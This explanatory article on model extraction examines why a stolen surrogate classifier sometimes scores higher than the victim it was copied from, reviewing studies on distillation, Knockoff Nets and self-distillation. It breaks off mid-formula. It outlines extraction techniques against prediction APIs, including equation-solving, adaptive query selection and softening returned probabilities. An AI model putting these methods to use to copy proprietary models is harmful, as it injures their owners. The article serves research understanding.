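# Why a stolen model can outperform the model it was copied from

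## How stealing a model resembles distilling one

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is an attack on machine-learning models that owners keep private but let others use. A company trains a classifier and sells access to it through an online service that returns a prediction for each input a customer sends. An attacker sends many inputs and trains a second model on the predictions. The private model is the victim and the attacker's copy is the surrogate, though many papers call the victim the "target" or "oracle" and the surrogate the "knockoff", "substitute" or "clone". The method closely resembles knowledge distillation, in which engineers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), with the owner's consent.

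A surrogate often does worse than its victim, as one would expect, since everything it learns about the task comes from a limited sample of the victim's answers, mistakes included. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), a surrogate of Microsoft's Bing translator scored 32.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 32.9 for Bing itself. Xu, He and colleagues wrote in *Student Surpasses Teacher* (2021) that no earlier stolen model had outperformed its original. But in some experiments, a surrogate with the victim's own architecture (the same arrangement of layers and connections) scores higher than the victim on the victim's own task.

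### The attack

Some attacks recover the victim model exactly. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed this for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of *d* input features into a probability. The model has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, and each probability it returns gives the attacker one linear equation in them, so *d* + 1 queries are usually enough. The researchers made a perfect copy of a digit classifier they had trained on Amazon's service, using 650 queries in 70 seconds.

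A perfect copy gives the same answers as the victim and so cannot beat it. The puzzle belongs to the commoner kind of attack, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, split into querying and training. The attacker first chooses a query set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, grades these by how much the attacker knows: the victim's actual training data, data from the same problem, unrelated data of the same type (any photographs at all, for an image classifier), or artificial data. The attacker sends each input to the victim *V*, stores the answer $V(x_i)$, and then adjusts the parameters of the surrogate *S* to make this quantity small:

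$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(V(x_i),\,S(x_i)\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

*H* is the cross-entropy. For a given answer *p* from the victim, it is smallest when the surrogate's probabilities *q* equal *p*. The formula does not include the true label of $x_i$.

The victim's answer may be a hard label, which is a single class name such as "cat", or a soft label, which is a probability for every class (0.90 cat, 0.08 fox, 0.02 dog). Services can also return something in between, such as the five most likely classes with their probabilities.

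### Distillation

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace a large network, or an ensemble that averages several networks' predictions, with a small network that takes little computation to run. They argued that much of what a trained classifier has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong classes. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A hard label omits this information because it names only the correct class.

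A soft label keeps it, though often in numbers too small to matter in training. A network might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and the cross-entropy hardly registers either. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities. A classifier first computes a score for each class, its logit $z_i$, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. They divide every logit by a temperature *T* beforehand:

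$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

For example, if the teacher's logits were 8 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities at the usual temperature of 1 would be about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0003. At a temperature of 4, they would be about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The order is the same, but the larger difference between the garbage truck and carrot probabilities makes it easier for the student to learn that BMWs resemble garbage trucks more than carrots.

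Where true labels *y* are available, the student trains on both sources at once. With $p^{(T)}$ for the teacher's probabilities at temperature *T*, $q^{(T)}$ for the student's, and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},q^{(T)}\big) + \lambda\,H\big(y,q^{(1)}\big)$$

The factor *T*² keeps the two parts of the loss in balance. The gradient of the first cross-entropy with respect to each of the student's logits is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, and at high temperatures $q_i - p_i$ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*. Without the correction, raising the temperature would make the true labels dominate training. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low weight on the true labels, but they still found that term useful. A small student usually cannot match its teacher exactly, and it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer.

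They tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against that class, it misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. The student had learned about threes from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

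### What the attacker has to do without

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that an attacker can use distillation methods in which the student sees only the teacher's outputs and trains after the teacher is finished. Even with these methods, the attacker has less to work with than an engineer distilling a model.

The attacker usually can't get the victim's training data, so the query set may cover the task poorly. The attacker usually lacks true labels too, which removes the second term of the distillation loss, the only part that could directly train the surrogate not to copy the victim's mistakes. So true labels, which may explain why a distilled student outperforms its teacher, can't explain why a surrogate trained only on the victim's outputs outperforms the victim.

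The attacker also cannot set the temperature inside the victim, but can reproduce its effect if the service returns all its probabilities in full. Raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives exactly what the victim would have produced at temperature *T*, because each probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i)$. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used this method to soften a victim's answers, with a temperature of 1.5. The method fails on rounded outputs, because a probability of 10⁻⁶ reported as 0.000 stays zero at any temperature.

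Hard labels give only the predicted class, so there are no probabilities to soften. An attacker can still steal the model, but some of the label-only attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tested needed up to 100 times as many queries as their equation-solving attacks. Hard labels are also useful for testing why a stolen model can outperform the original, because a surrogate that did so after seeing only class names could not owe its advantage to the relative probabilities of the wrong classes.

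### Overfitting and regularisation

The usual explanation for surrogates that outperform their victims is that the victim's probabilities regularise them. Suppose 1,000 training photographs of cats and dogs include 30 with the wrong label. A large network can memorise all 1,000 and score 100% on them, but to do so it has to rely on accidental details, such as the red sofa behind a cat mislabelled "dog". It will then misclassify other cats on red sofas as dogs. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new inputs. Regularisation is anything in training that reduces overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters or stopping early. A regularised network might score only 97% on the training photographs and still do better on new ones.

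Hinton and colleagues measured the effect in a speech recogniser that assigns short slices of sound to classes. When they trained the network with hard labels on 3% of the available recordings, it classified 67.3% of the training slices correctly but only 44.5% of the test slices, and they had to stop training early to keep it from getting worse. With soft labels on the same 3%, it classified 65.4% of the training slices and 57.0% of the test slices correctly, and they didn't need to stop early. A network trained on all the recordings classified 58.9% of the test slices correctly.

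They presented this as evidence that soft labels regularise, and the smaller gap between training and test performance supports this. But the soft labels came from a model that had trained on all the recordings, so the labels carried knowledge from the other 97% in addition to any regularising effect. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Two measures describe a surrogate. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which it gives the true label. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. For *N* test inputs with true labels $y_i$, and with $S(x_i)$ and $V(x_i)$ now standing for each model's top class,

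$$\text{Accuracy}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[S(x_i)=y_i\big], \qquad \text{Fidelity}(S,V) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[S(x_i)=V(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. The names vary between papers: what Tramèr and colleagues call "extraction accuracy" is agreement with the victim, and therefore fidelity.

Ten test images are enough to show the two measures coming apart.

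| Image | True label | Victim | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | cat | cat | cat |
| 8 | dog | dog | cat |
| 9 | dog | cat | dog |
| 10 | dog | cat | dog |

The victim is right on eight images and the surrogate on nine, although they agree on only seven. The surrogate corrects two of the victim's errors and adds one of its own. Its lead equals the number of errors it corrects minus the number it adds, so it can't exceed the number of inputs on which the two models disagree. A surrogate with 97% fidelity can therefore beat its victim by at most three percentage points.

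Some disagreement between a surrogate and its victim is hard to avoid. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using the victim's own starting weights and order of training data, and fidelity on the test set still reached only 93.7%. With that much disagreement, a surrogate could be about six points more accurate than the victim or about six points less. This makes it possible for the surrogate to outperform the victim, but not likely, so we still need to explain why it would correct more of the victim's errors than it adds.

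### Three meanings of "outperform"

In their review of 47 attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues warn that a surrogate's accuracy means little unless the victim's accuracy is reported too. It is just as useful to know the accuracy of a model trained on true labels for the same inputs. Papers differ in which of these three accuracies they compare when they call a surrogate or student "better".

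| Experiment | Victim or teacher | Model trained on true labels | Surrogate or student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues | 67 errors | 146 errors | 74 errors |
| ImageNet, Jagielski and colleagues | 97.2% | 93.70% | 94.26% |
| Financial texts, Xu and colleagues | 74.94% | 97.72% | 83.59% |

In the first two rows, the surrogate scores higher than the model trained on true labels but lower than the victim. ImageNet is a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a prediction counts as right in these percentages if the true class is among the model's top five. The ImageNet victim was trained on a billion Instagram images, and the surrogate on about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures with the victim's probabilities as labels. The surrogate did slightly better with those labels than a model trained on ImageNet's own, but it still finished about three points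 behind the victim.

The financial row has the opposite pattern. Xu and colleagues trained a victim to tell positive from negative film reviews, had it label a set of financial texts, and trained a surrogate of the same type on those labels. The surrogate beat the victim by more than eight points on financial texts. But the victim had trained only on film reviews, while the surrogate had trained on the same kind of text as the test. A model trained on true labels for the financial texts easily beat both. The result shows that a thief can adapt a stolen model to a new domain, but not whether the surrogate would have beaten the victim on film reviews.

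The puzzle is about a stronger claim than either of these, that the surrogate beats the victim on the victim's own task and on the same test set. The model trained on true labels is still a useful comparison here, provided it shares the surrogate's architecture, inputs and training routine. If it beats the victim by as much as the surrogate does, training on the victim's answers gave no advantage over training on true labels, and the more likely explanation is that the attacker trained the network better than the victim's owner did.

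## The stolen image classifier that beat its victim

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy and colleagues trained four victim image classifiers, copied each one several times using different query sets, and tested the victims and copies on the same held-out images. One copy scored 82.6%, while its victim scored 78.8%. The copy had the same architecture, pre-training and training images as its victim, but was trained without the true labels. *Knockoff Nets* credits the gain to soft labels in half a sentence, because its main subject is how to steal a model with few queries.

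### Four victims and their surrogates

Three of the four tasks used photographs of everyday objects (Caltech256), birds (CUBS200), and indoor scenes such as casinos and kitchens (Indoor67). The fourth, Diabetic5, used retinal scans that clinicians had graded from 0 to 4 for damage caused by diabetes. Every victim was a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network for images, and had learned to classify ImageNet's photographs before it trained on its own task. The surrogates were also ResNet-34s pre-trained on ImageNet.

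In the run that produced the 82.6%, Orekondy and colleagues queried the victim with its entire training set. They kept the full list of probabilities it returned for each image and trained the surrogate to match them at the usual temperature of 1. They called this a special case of knowledge distillation and used it as a reference point for their more realistic attacks, since a thief would rarely have the owner's training images.

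| Task | Classes | Training images | Test images | Victim | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 23,300 | 6,400 | 78.8% | 82.6% |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 6,000 | 5,800 | 76.5% | 70.3% |
| Indoor67 | 67 | 14,300 | 1,300 | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 34,100 | 1,000 | 58.1% | 54.3% |

The surrogate beat the model it learned from on one of four tasks, Caltech256, where it misclassified 17.4% of test images, compared with 21.2% for the original. It roughly tied on Indoor67 and scored lower on the other two.

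The bird result does not fit well with an explanation based on overfitting. CUBS200 has about 30 training images per species, while Caltech256 has about 90 per class. With so few examples, the bird classifier should have been more prone to overfitting, and a surrogate trained on regularising labels should have had more to gain. Instead, the surrogate finished 6.2 points behind the bird classifier.

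### Choosing queries from 2.2 million images

Two more surrogates beat their victims in a different set of runs. For these, Orekondy and colleagues merged the training images of all four victims with ImageNet and part of OpenImages, a collection of photographs from Flickr. The pool held 2.2 million images under 2,129 class labels. An adaptive method then chose which images to send to the victim.

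At each step, the method picks a class label from the pool, draws a few images with that label and sends them to the victim. It then scores the answers by the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. If the gap is larger than recent ones, the method becomes more likely to pick that label again. This should lead it to the victim's training data, because a classifier tends to be most confident about images like the ones it trained on. In the bird run, the method first picked mostly images from the victim's training set. After using those up, it moved on to related pictures such as ostriches.

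With 60,000 queries chosen this way, the surrogates scored 82.7% on Caltech256 (the victim scored 78.8%) and 76.3% on Indoor67 (the victim scored 74.9%). They scored lower than their victims on CUBS200, at 74.7%, and Diabetic5, at 48.3%. Surrogates trained on 60,000 images drawn at random from the same pool scored lower than their victims on all four tasks, including 76.6% on Caltech256. A random draw of that size would contain only about 640 of the Caltech256 victim's 23,300 training images.

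The adaptive surrogate could use more than twice as many images as the Caltech256 victim had trained on, yet it scored only 0.1 points higher than the surrogate trained only on the victim's training images. Extra images therefore don't seem to explain why the surrogate beat the victim on Caltech256. For birds, however, they raised the surrogate's score by 4.4 points.

Orekondy and colleagues also ran 16 attacks in which the query images came only from ImageNet or only from OpenImages, which is closer to what a real thief could do. None of the surrogates beat its victim. The best surrogate on Caltech256 scored 76.2%.

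### How much could be chance

A test set is a sample, so a model's score on it differs somewhat from its accuracy on all the images it might ever meet. For a model with accuracy *p* and a test set of *N* images, the typical size of this error (the standard error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This comes to about 0.5 percentage points for the Caltech256 victim (*p* = 0.788, *N* = 6,400) and about 1.2 points for the Indoor67 victim, which has only 1,300 test images.

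The surrogate's score also has a standard error. If the two models had been tested on separate samples of images, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. For Caltech256 that is √(0.51² + 0.47²), or 0.7 points. The following table shows the result for every task, in percentage points.

| Task | Lead with the victim's training images | Lead with the adaptive method | Standard error of the lead |
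|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | +3.8 | +3.9 | 0.7 |
| CUBS200 | −6.2 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| Indoor67 | −0.5 | +1.4 | 1.7 |
| Diabetic5 | −3.8 | −9.8 | 2.2 |

The Caltech256 lead is more than five standard errors, so the choice of test images can't account for it. The 1.4-point lead on Indoor67 is less than one standard error, or about 18 images, and could easily be chance. The 3.8-point deficit on Diabetic5 is as large as the Caltech256 lead, but it could also easily be chance because that test set is so small.

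These standard errors are probably somewhat too large. Both models were tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so some of the random error cancels out when their accuracies are compared. *Supplementary Material for “Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?”* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) describes a test that accounts for this. For each image, the test randomly chooses whether to swap the two models' predictions, then recomputes the gap in accuracy. It repeats this many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Running the test requires both models' answers on every image, not just their overall accuracies. But the Indoor67 lead would reach two standard errors only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 6% of the images. Two models that each miss about a quarter of the images probably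 differ more often than that.

### Differences in training

Soft labels are only one possible explanation for the Caltech256 gain. According to the training settings in Orekondy and colleagues' paper and its appendix, the victim and surrogate differed in more than their labels.

| | Victim | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | True labels | Victim's probabilities |
| Starting weights | ImageNet pre-training | ImageNet pre-training |
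| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.5 | Same |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Passes over the training set | 200 | 100 |
| Cuts in learning rate | To a tenth, every 60 passes | Same |
| Extra weight for rare classes | On Diabetic5 only | Never |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters. The victim started with a learning rate ten times the surrogate's and trained for twice as long, so the surrogate may have kept more of what the network had learned from ImageNet. That could improve the surrogate's performance on Caltech256 whatever kind of labels it was trained on.

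Diabetic5 shows how much such a choice can matter. In its training set, the most common grade has 30 times as many scans as the rarest, but the test set has 200 scans of each. A network trained in the ordinary way learns to favour the common grades and so does badly on the balanced test. To prevent this, Orekondy and colleagues weighted the loss for each grade by the number of scans in the rarest grade divided by the number in that grade. They estimate that this raised accuracy by about eight points. They did not apply the weights when they trained the surrogate.

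Without the weights, the Diabetic5 victim would have scored about 50%, below the surrogate's 54.3%. So one setting in the owner's training determines which model scores higher, even though the surrogate learned from probabilities in both cases.

### The explanation and its missing control

Orekondy and colleagues attribute the Caltech256 gain to the "regularizing effect of training on soft-labels" and cite Hinton and colleagues' work on distillation. The control would be another ResNet-34 trained on the same images and with the same settings as the surrogate, but with true labels. Orekondy and colleagues report no such model in the main text.

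Orekondy and colleagues come closer in the appendix, where they plot the accuracy of models trained on increasing numbers of the victim's training images, with either true labels or the victim's probabilities. They call the two comparable overall, but say the probabilities did better on Caltech256 and Diabetic5. They again credit regularisation, adding that it helped on an imbalanced dataset.

This is some evidence for their explanation, but it is unclear how much, because they do not specify the settings for the models with true labels. The caption suggests that they used the victims' own settings. If so, this comparison has the same problem as the main one. But on Diabetic5 the fully trained victim beat the surrogate by 3.8 points, so if training on probabilities did better in the plot, the model with true labels was probably not trained like the victim. It may have lacked the extra weight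 for rare grades.

If so, the Caltech256 comparison is a fairer test of soft labels than the Diabetic5 comparison. The Diabetic5 probabilities came from a victim that had trained with the weights, so they would pass some of that correction on to the surrogate. A model trained on true labels without the weights would get none of it, so the surrogate could outperform that model without any regularisation.

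### Later runs on the same tasks

Two groups later repeated parts of these experiments, but neither repeated the run with all of the victim's training images. Zhang, Fang and Shi came closest in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021). They again used a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet for both the victim and the surrogate, but allowed only 10,000 queries, drawn at random from the Caltech256 images. The surrogate scored 78.1% and the victim 78.4%, a difference well within sampling error.

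The surrogate only tied with the victim, but it had fewer than half of the images, so the tie is not strong evidence against the original result. It did surprisingly well with so few. Either images labelled with the victim's probabilities were more than twice as useful as images with true labels, or the victim had learned less from its images than it could have. Training a model on true labels for the same 10,000 images would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this. They were more interested in pre-training, and found that the surrogate's score fell to 20.1% without it.

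Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, reproduced the attack with the learning rates and numbers of training passes that Orekondy and colleagues had used for the victim and the surrogate. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs as queries. Every surrogate scored lower than its victim: 72.2% against 74.6% on Caltech256, 70.9% against 77.2% on CUBS200, and 53.5% against 71.1% on Diabetic5. The surrogates also scored lower than two victims the team added, one for traffic signs and one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles). These results agree with Orekondy and colleagues' results for queries from outside the victim's training data, but the team didn't test the case in which a surrogate had outperformed its victim.

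In the reproduction, Atli and colleagues' Caltech256 victim scored 74.6%, 4.2 points below the original's 78.8%. They divided the images into training and test sets slightly differently, but the other main settings were the same. So a network's accuracy can change by more than the surrogate's 3.8-point lead when another group trains it in much the same way. The sampling error calculated above doesn't include this variation, because it covers only the choice of test images. Orekondy and colleagues give one accuracy for each model, so part of the gain could be due to chance in training that made the victim somewhat weaker or the surrogate stronger.

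### Three kinds of label for the same images

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) includes the control missing from *Knockoff Nets*, although its aim was to examine whether stealing a model is cheaper than training one. If the victim's answers are no more useful than ordinary labels, a thief who already has suitable images could pay people to label them instead.

They gave the attacker a share of the victim's training data and trained separate surrogates on the victim's full probabilities, its top class alone, and the true labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task in which a model judges how two sentences are logically related. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of images. With 10% of the training set, the CIFAR-10 surrogate scored 79.21%, and with 50% it scored 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the victim. The kind of label made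 almost no difference. Surrogates with 30% of the images also improved at about the same rate during training, whichever labels they had.

The exceptions came when the attacker had few suitable images. With 5% of the training set, the victim's probabilities (soft labels) helped somewhat, but the benefit disappeared as the share grew. They helped more when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and filled the rest of the query set with random noise. The surrogate then scored 26.43% with hard labels and 47.24% with soft labels. With 10% of the real images, the scores were 81.31% and 82.56%.

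In an appendix, Shafran and colleagues repeated the comparison on Caltech256, CUBS200 and Indoor67. They used the victims that Orekondy and colleagues had released, with pre-trained ResNet-34 surrogates and the training details from *Knockoff Nets*. Again, soft, hard and true labels worked about equally well, and in most cases an attacker with more than half of the training images could nearly match the victim. This makes Zhang and colleagues' result less puzzling, because if a model trained on about half of the images with true labels can also nearly match the victim, we don't need a special property of the victim's probabilities to explain the 10,000-query surrogate's score.

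The results also count against the explanation in *Knockoff Nets*. If soft labels had produced the whole 3.8-point gain on Caltech256, surrogates trained on true labels for the same images should trail by about that much. Shafran and colleagues found no such gap. Together with the surrogate's original score of 82.6%, their finding suggests that the victim's owner could have trained a model that scored well above 78.8% by using the true labels and the surrogate's training settings.

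That is an inference from two papers, and neither reports the number that would confirm it. Shafran and colleagues show the Caltech256 comparison as a plot and describe the differences in words, so soft labels could still add a point or so of accuracy. They also weren't asking whether any surrogate beat its victim. Their description of the Caltech256 results conflicts with Orekondy and colleagues' appendix, where training on the victim's probabilities worked better than training on true labels. Soft labels are therefore not an established explanation for the gain, but the evidence doesn't show that they contributed nothing.

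The effect is likely to be small in this setting because a network that has trained on the same photograph 200 times will usually give nearly all the probability to its true class. The victim's hard labels for its own training images would then be almost identical to the true labels. At a temperature of 1, its soft labels would not be much softer, so they could provide little regularisation.

For unfamiliar images, the kind of label matters much more. When Atli and colleagues used ImageNet images as queries, their Caltech256 surrogate scored 68.5% when trained on the victim's probabilities and 41.9% when trained on only its top class. On CUBS200, the scores were 54.8% and 18.0%. Orekondy and colleagues found a smaller loss on Caltech256, where surrogates trained on only the top class reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy of those trained on full probabilities. Training on the five highest probabilities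 was enough to reach 96%.

The likely reason is that an ImageNet photograph often has no correct answer in the victim's task. If an attacker sends a picture of a toaster to a bird classifier, the name of one species reveals very little about how the classifier responds to shapes and colours, but 200 probabilities reveal much more. This extra information about the victim is different from protection against overfitting, and it didn't make any surrogate better than its victim. In these experiments, soft labels helped most with unfamiliar images, where every surrogate did worse than its victim, and least with the victim's own training images, where the Caltech256 surrogate beat its victim.

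## Students that outperform teachers of the same size

Distillation between models with the same architecture, like the Caltech256 surrogate and its victim, is called self-distillation. Researchers who study it train both models themselves, so they can use the same training routine for teacher and student. If they do and the student still outperforms the teacher, better training settings can't be the reason.

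### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a teacher on true labels until it stopped improving. They then started a new network of the same architecture from different random weights and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for the same images, using the same schedule and a temperature of 1. The student could then be used as the teacher for another new network, and this could be repeated for several generations.

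Most of the tests used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network got wrong, for four versions of the DenseNet architecture. The first number in each name is the depth in layers, and the second is the number of features that each layer adds. Two students with different random seeds learned from each teacher, and the later generations descend from student B.

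| Network | Teacher | Student A | Student B | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.13 | 16.13 | not trained |

All eight first-generation students beat their teachers. The A students averaged 16.5% error, compared with 17.5% for the teachers. The teachers also serve as the control missing from *Knockoff Nets*, because they were trained on true labels with the same architecture, images and schedule as the students.

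The size of the gain is uncertain. The two DenseNet-112-33 students differed only in their random seed, yet one improved on the teacher by 1.30 points and the other by 0.64. Each pair of students also shares a teacher, so a teacher that happened to turn out badly would inflate both gains. Still, chance is unlikely to explain gains in all four architectures.

Furlanello and colleagues also trained students on the true labels and the teacher's probabilities together. These students had an average error rate of 16.9%, slightly worse than those trained on the probabilities alone. So a student can beat its teacher without separate access to the true labels, and in principle a stolen copy can too.

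The gains stopped after a few generations. DenseNet-90-60 got worse in the third generation and DenseNet-80-120 didn't improve in the second, although the best single model overall was a third-generation DenseNet-80-80. Averaging the predictions of two or three generations worked better, with error rates between 14.9% and 15.8%. But according to a review, *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), such an ensemble does no better than one made of the same number of networks trained from scratch.

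Results for other networks were less consistent. With Wide ResNets, another family of image classifiers, the student beat its teacher at three of four sizes on CIFAR-100, with error falling from 30.05% to 29.43%, from 25.32% to 24.38% and from 19.08% to 18.25%. At the fourth size, error rose from 20.88% to 20.93%. On CIFAR-10, five of eight students beat their teachers. The other three, including the largest network of each family, did slightly worse.

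Two small language models improved as well. Their perplexity on held-out text, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, fell from 80.05 to 76.97 for one and from 71.87 to 68.56 for the other. These students had to train on the real next words in addition to the teacher's probabilities. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this was because their image teachers generally classified every CIFAR training image correctly, while the language teachers were still far from predicting their training text.

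### Which part of the teacher's output helps

A teacher's probabilities contain at least two kinds of information: its confidence on each image, and the relative probabilities it assigns to the wrong classes. Furlanello and colleagues designed two controls to separate these.

At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the loss is $q_i - p_i$, the student's probability for class *i* minus the teacher's. A true label replaces $p_i$ with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that class is almost the same as with a true label. If the teacher gives it only 0.50, the gradient pushes the student less strongly towards that class. Soft labels might therefore work merely by giving less weight to images that the teacher is less confident about.

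One control tests this directly. The student trains on true labels, but each image counts in proportion to the teacher's highest probability for it. In a batch of *b* images, image *s* gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{\max_i p_{i,s}}{\sum_{u=1}^{b} \max_i p_{i,u}}$$

For example, if the teacher's highest probabilities for three images are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50, the weights are 0.41, 0.38 and 0.21. Ordinary training would give each image a weight of one third. These weights give the student no information about the wrong classes.

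In the other control, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities with all but the highest randomly shuffled. A label of 0.90 cat, 0.08 fox and 0.02 dog might become 0.90 cat, 0.02 fox and 0.08 dog. The shuffled label keeps the teacher's confidence and the same smaller numbers, but no longer shows that the picture looks more like a fox than a dog.

| Network | Teacher | Full probabilities | Weighted true labels | Shuffled probabilities |
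|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 17.12 | 16.34 |
| Average | 17.49 | 16.50 | 17.39 | 17.11 |

Weighting the images reduced the average error by only 0.1 points, so knowing which images are hard for the teacher apparently helps little by itself. The weighting helped the two smaller networks, made no difference to DenseNet-80-80 and hurt the largest.

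The shuffled probabilities helped all four networks, by an average of 0.4 points, or about two-fifths of the gain from the full probabilities. A student can therefore benefit from soft labels even when they misrepresent which classes resemble each other. The remaining 0.6 points would come from the real resemblances, which is the explanation Hinton and colleagues proposed for distillation in general. These shares are rough, because each figure comes from a single run and changing only the random seed moved one student's error by 0.66 points.

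Both controls pass on the teacher's confidence, but in different ways. Although weighting the true labels makes some images count less in training, the student is still trained to assign a probability of 1 to the true label on every image. With shuffled probabilities, the student is trained to match the teacher's probability, such as 0.90, so it learns to be less certain.

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Neural Networks in Generations*, took this further by deliberately making the teacher less certain. They added a term to its loss that encouraged it to give some probability to a few secondary classes. This often made the teacher less accurate, but its students became more accurate over the generations and eventually outperformed those from competing methods. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its probabilities are for training.

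### Stronger teachers and repeated rounds

The teachers in these experiments may simply have been undertrained. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, pointed out that the CIFAR-10 teachers in three earlier papers had scored between 80.5% and 93.65%. With better training settings, they got 95.56% from a smaller network, a ResNet-18, using true labels alone, which was higher than any of the self-distilled students in those papers.

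These stronger teachers still scored lower than their own students. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student scored 95.84%. When both models trained with heavy data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, the teacher scored 97.16% and the student 97.40%. The student's lead was larger on CIFAR-100, at 1.4 points without the augmentation and 2.5 points with it (80.71% against 78.22%).

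Repeating self-distillation added little. Pham and colleagues ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 in each of 12 settings. The first round raised average accuracy in 11 of them, by at most 0.3 points, but only three settings had higher accuracy after the third round than after the first. *Self-Distillation for Further Pre-training of Transformers* (2022) likewise found that the first round produced most of the gain on a flower-recognition task. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) offers one theoretical explanation, that each round strengthens regularisation, which helps only while the model has too little.

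Pham and colleagues also trained networks without a teacher, using SAM, an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Without heavy augmentation, the ResNet-18 trained this way scored 96.25%, about 0.4 points above the best self-distilled student. So a victim's owner could have obtained a gain of this size by other means, and a surrogate's lead over its victim partly reflects training improvements the owner didn't use.

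*Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), a more recent example from chemistry, trains networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Students trained on the reference data and the teacher's additional outputs only matched their teachers at first. They pulled ahead once the researchers varied the weights of the different parts of the loss during training, which cut the typical force error from 0.092 to 0.083 eV/Å. This change complicates the comparison, because the students' lead may owe as much to the new schedule as to the teacher.

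### Larger students and limited data

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled study of when students outperform their teachers. The students and teachers were language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Each student learned only from its teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, on text from a different part of the collection than the teacher had trained on. A thief with plenty of suitable inputs but no access to the victim's training data is in a similar position.

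Busbridge and colleagues measured each model's loss, meaning its cross-entropy on real text it had not trained on, where lower is better. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss $L_S$ from the teacher's loss $L_T$, the student's number of parameters $N_S$ and the number of tokens $D_S$ it trains on. In outline, it is

$$L_S = L_T + f\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

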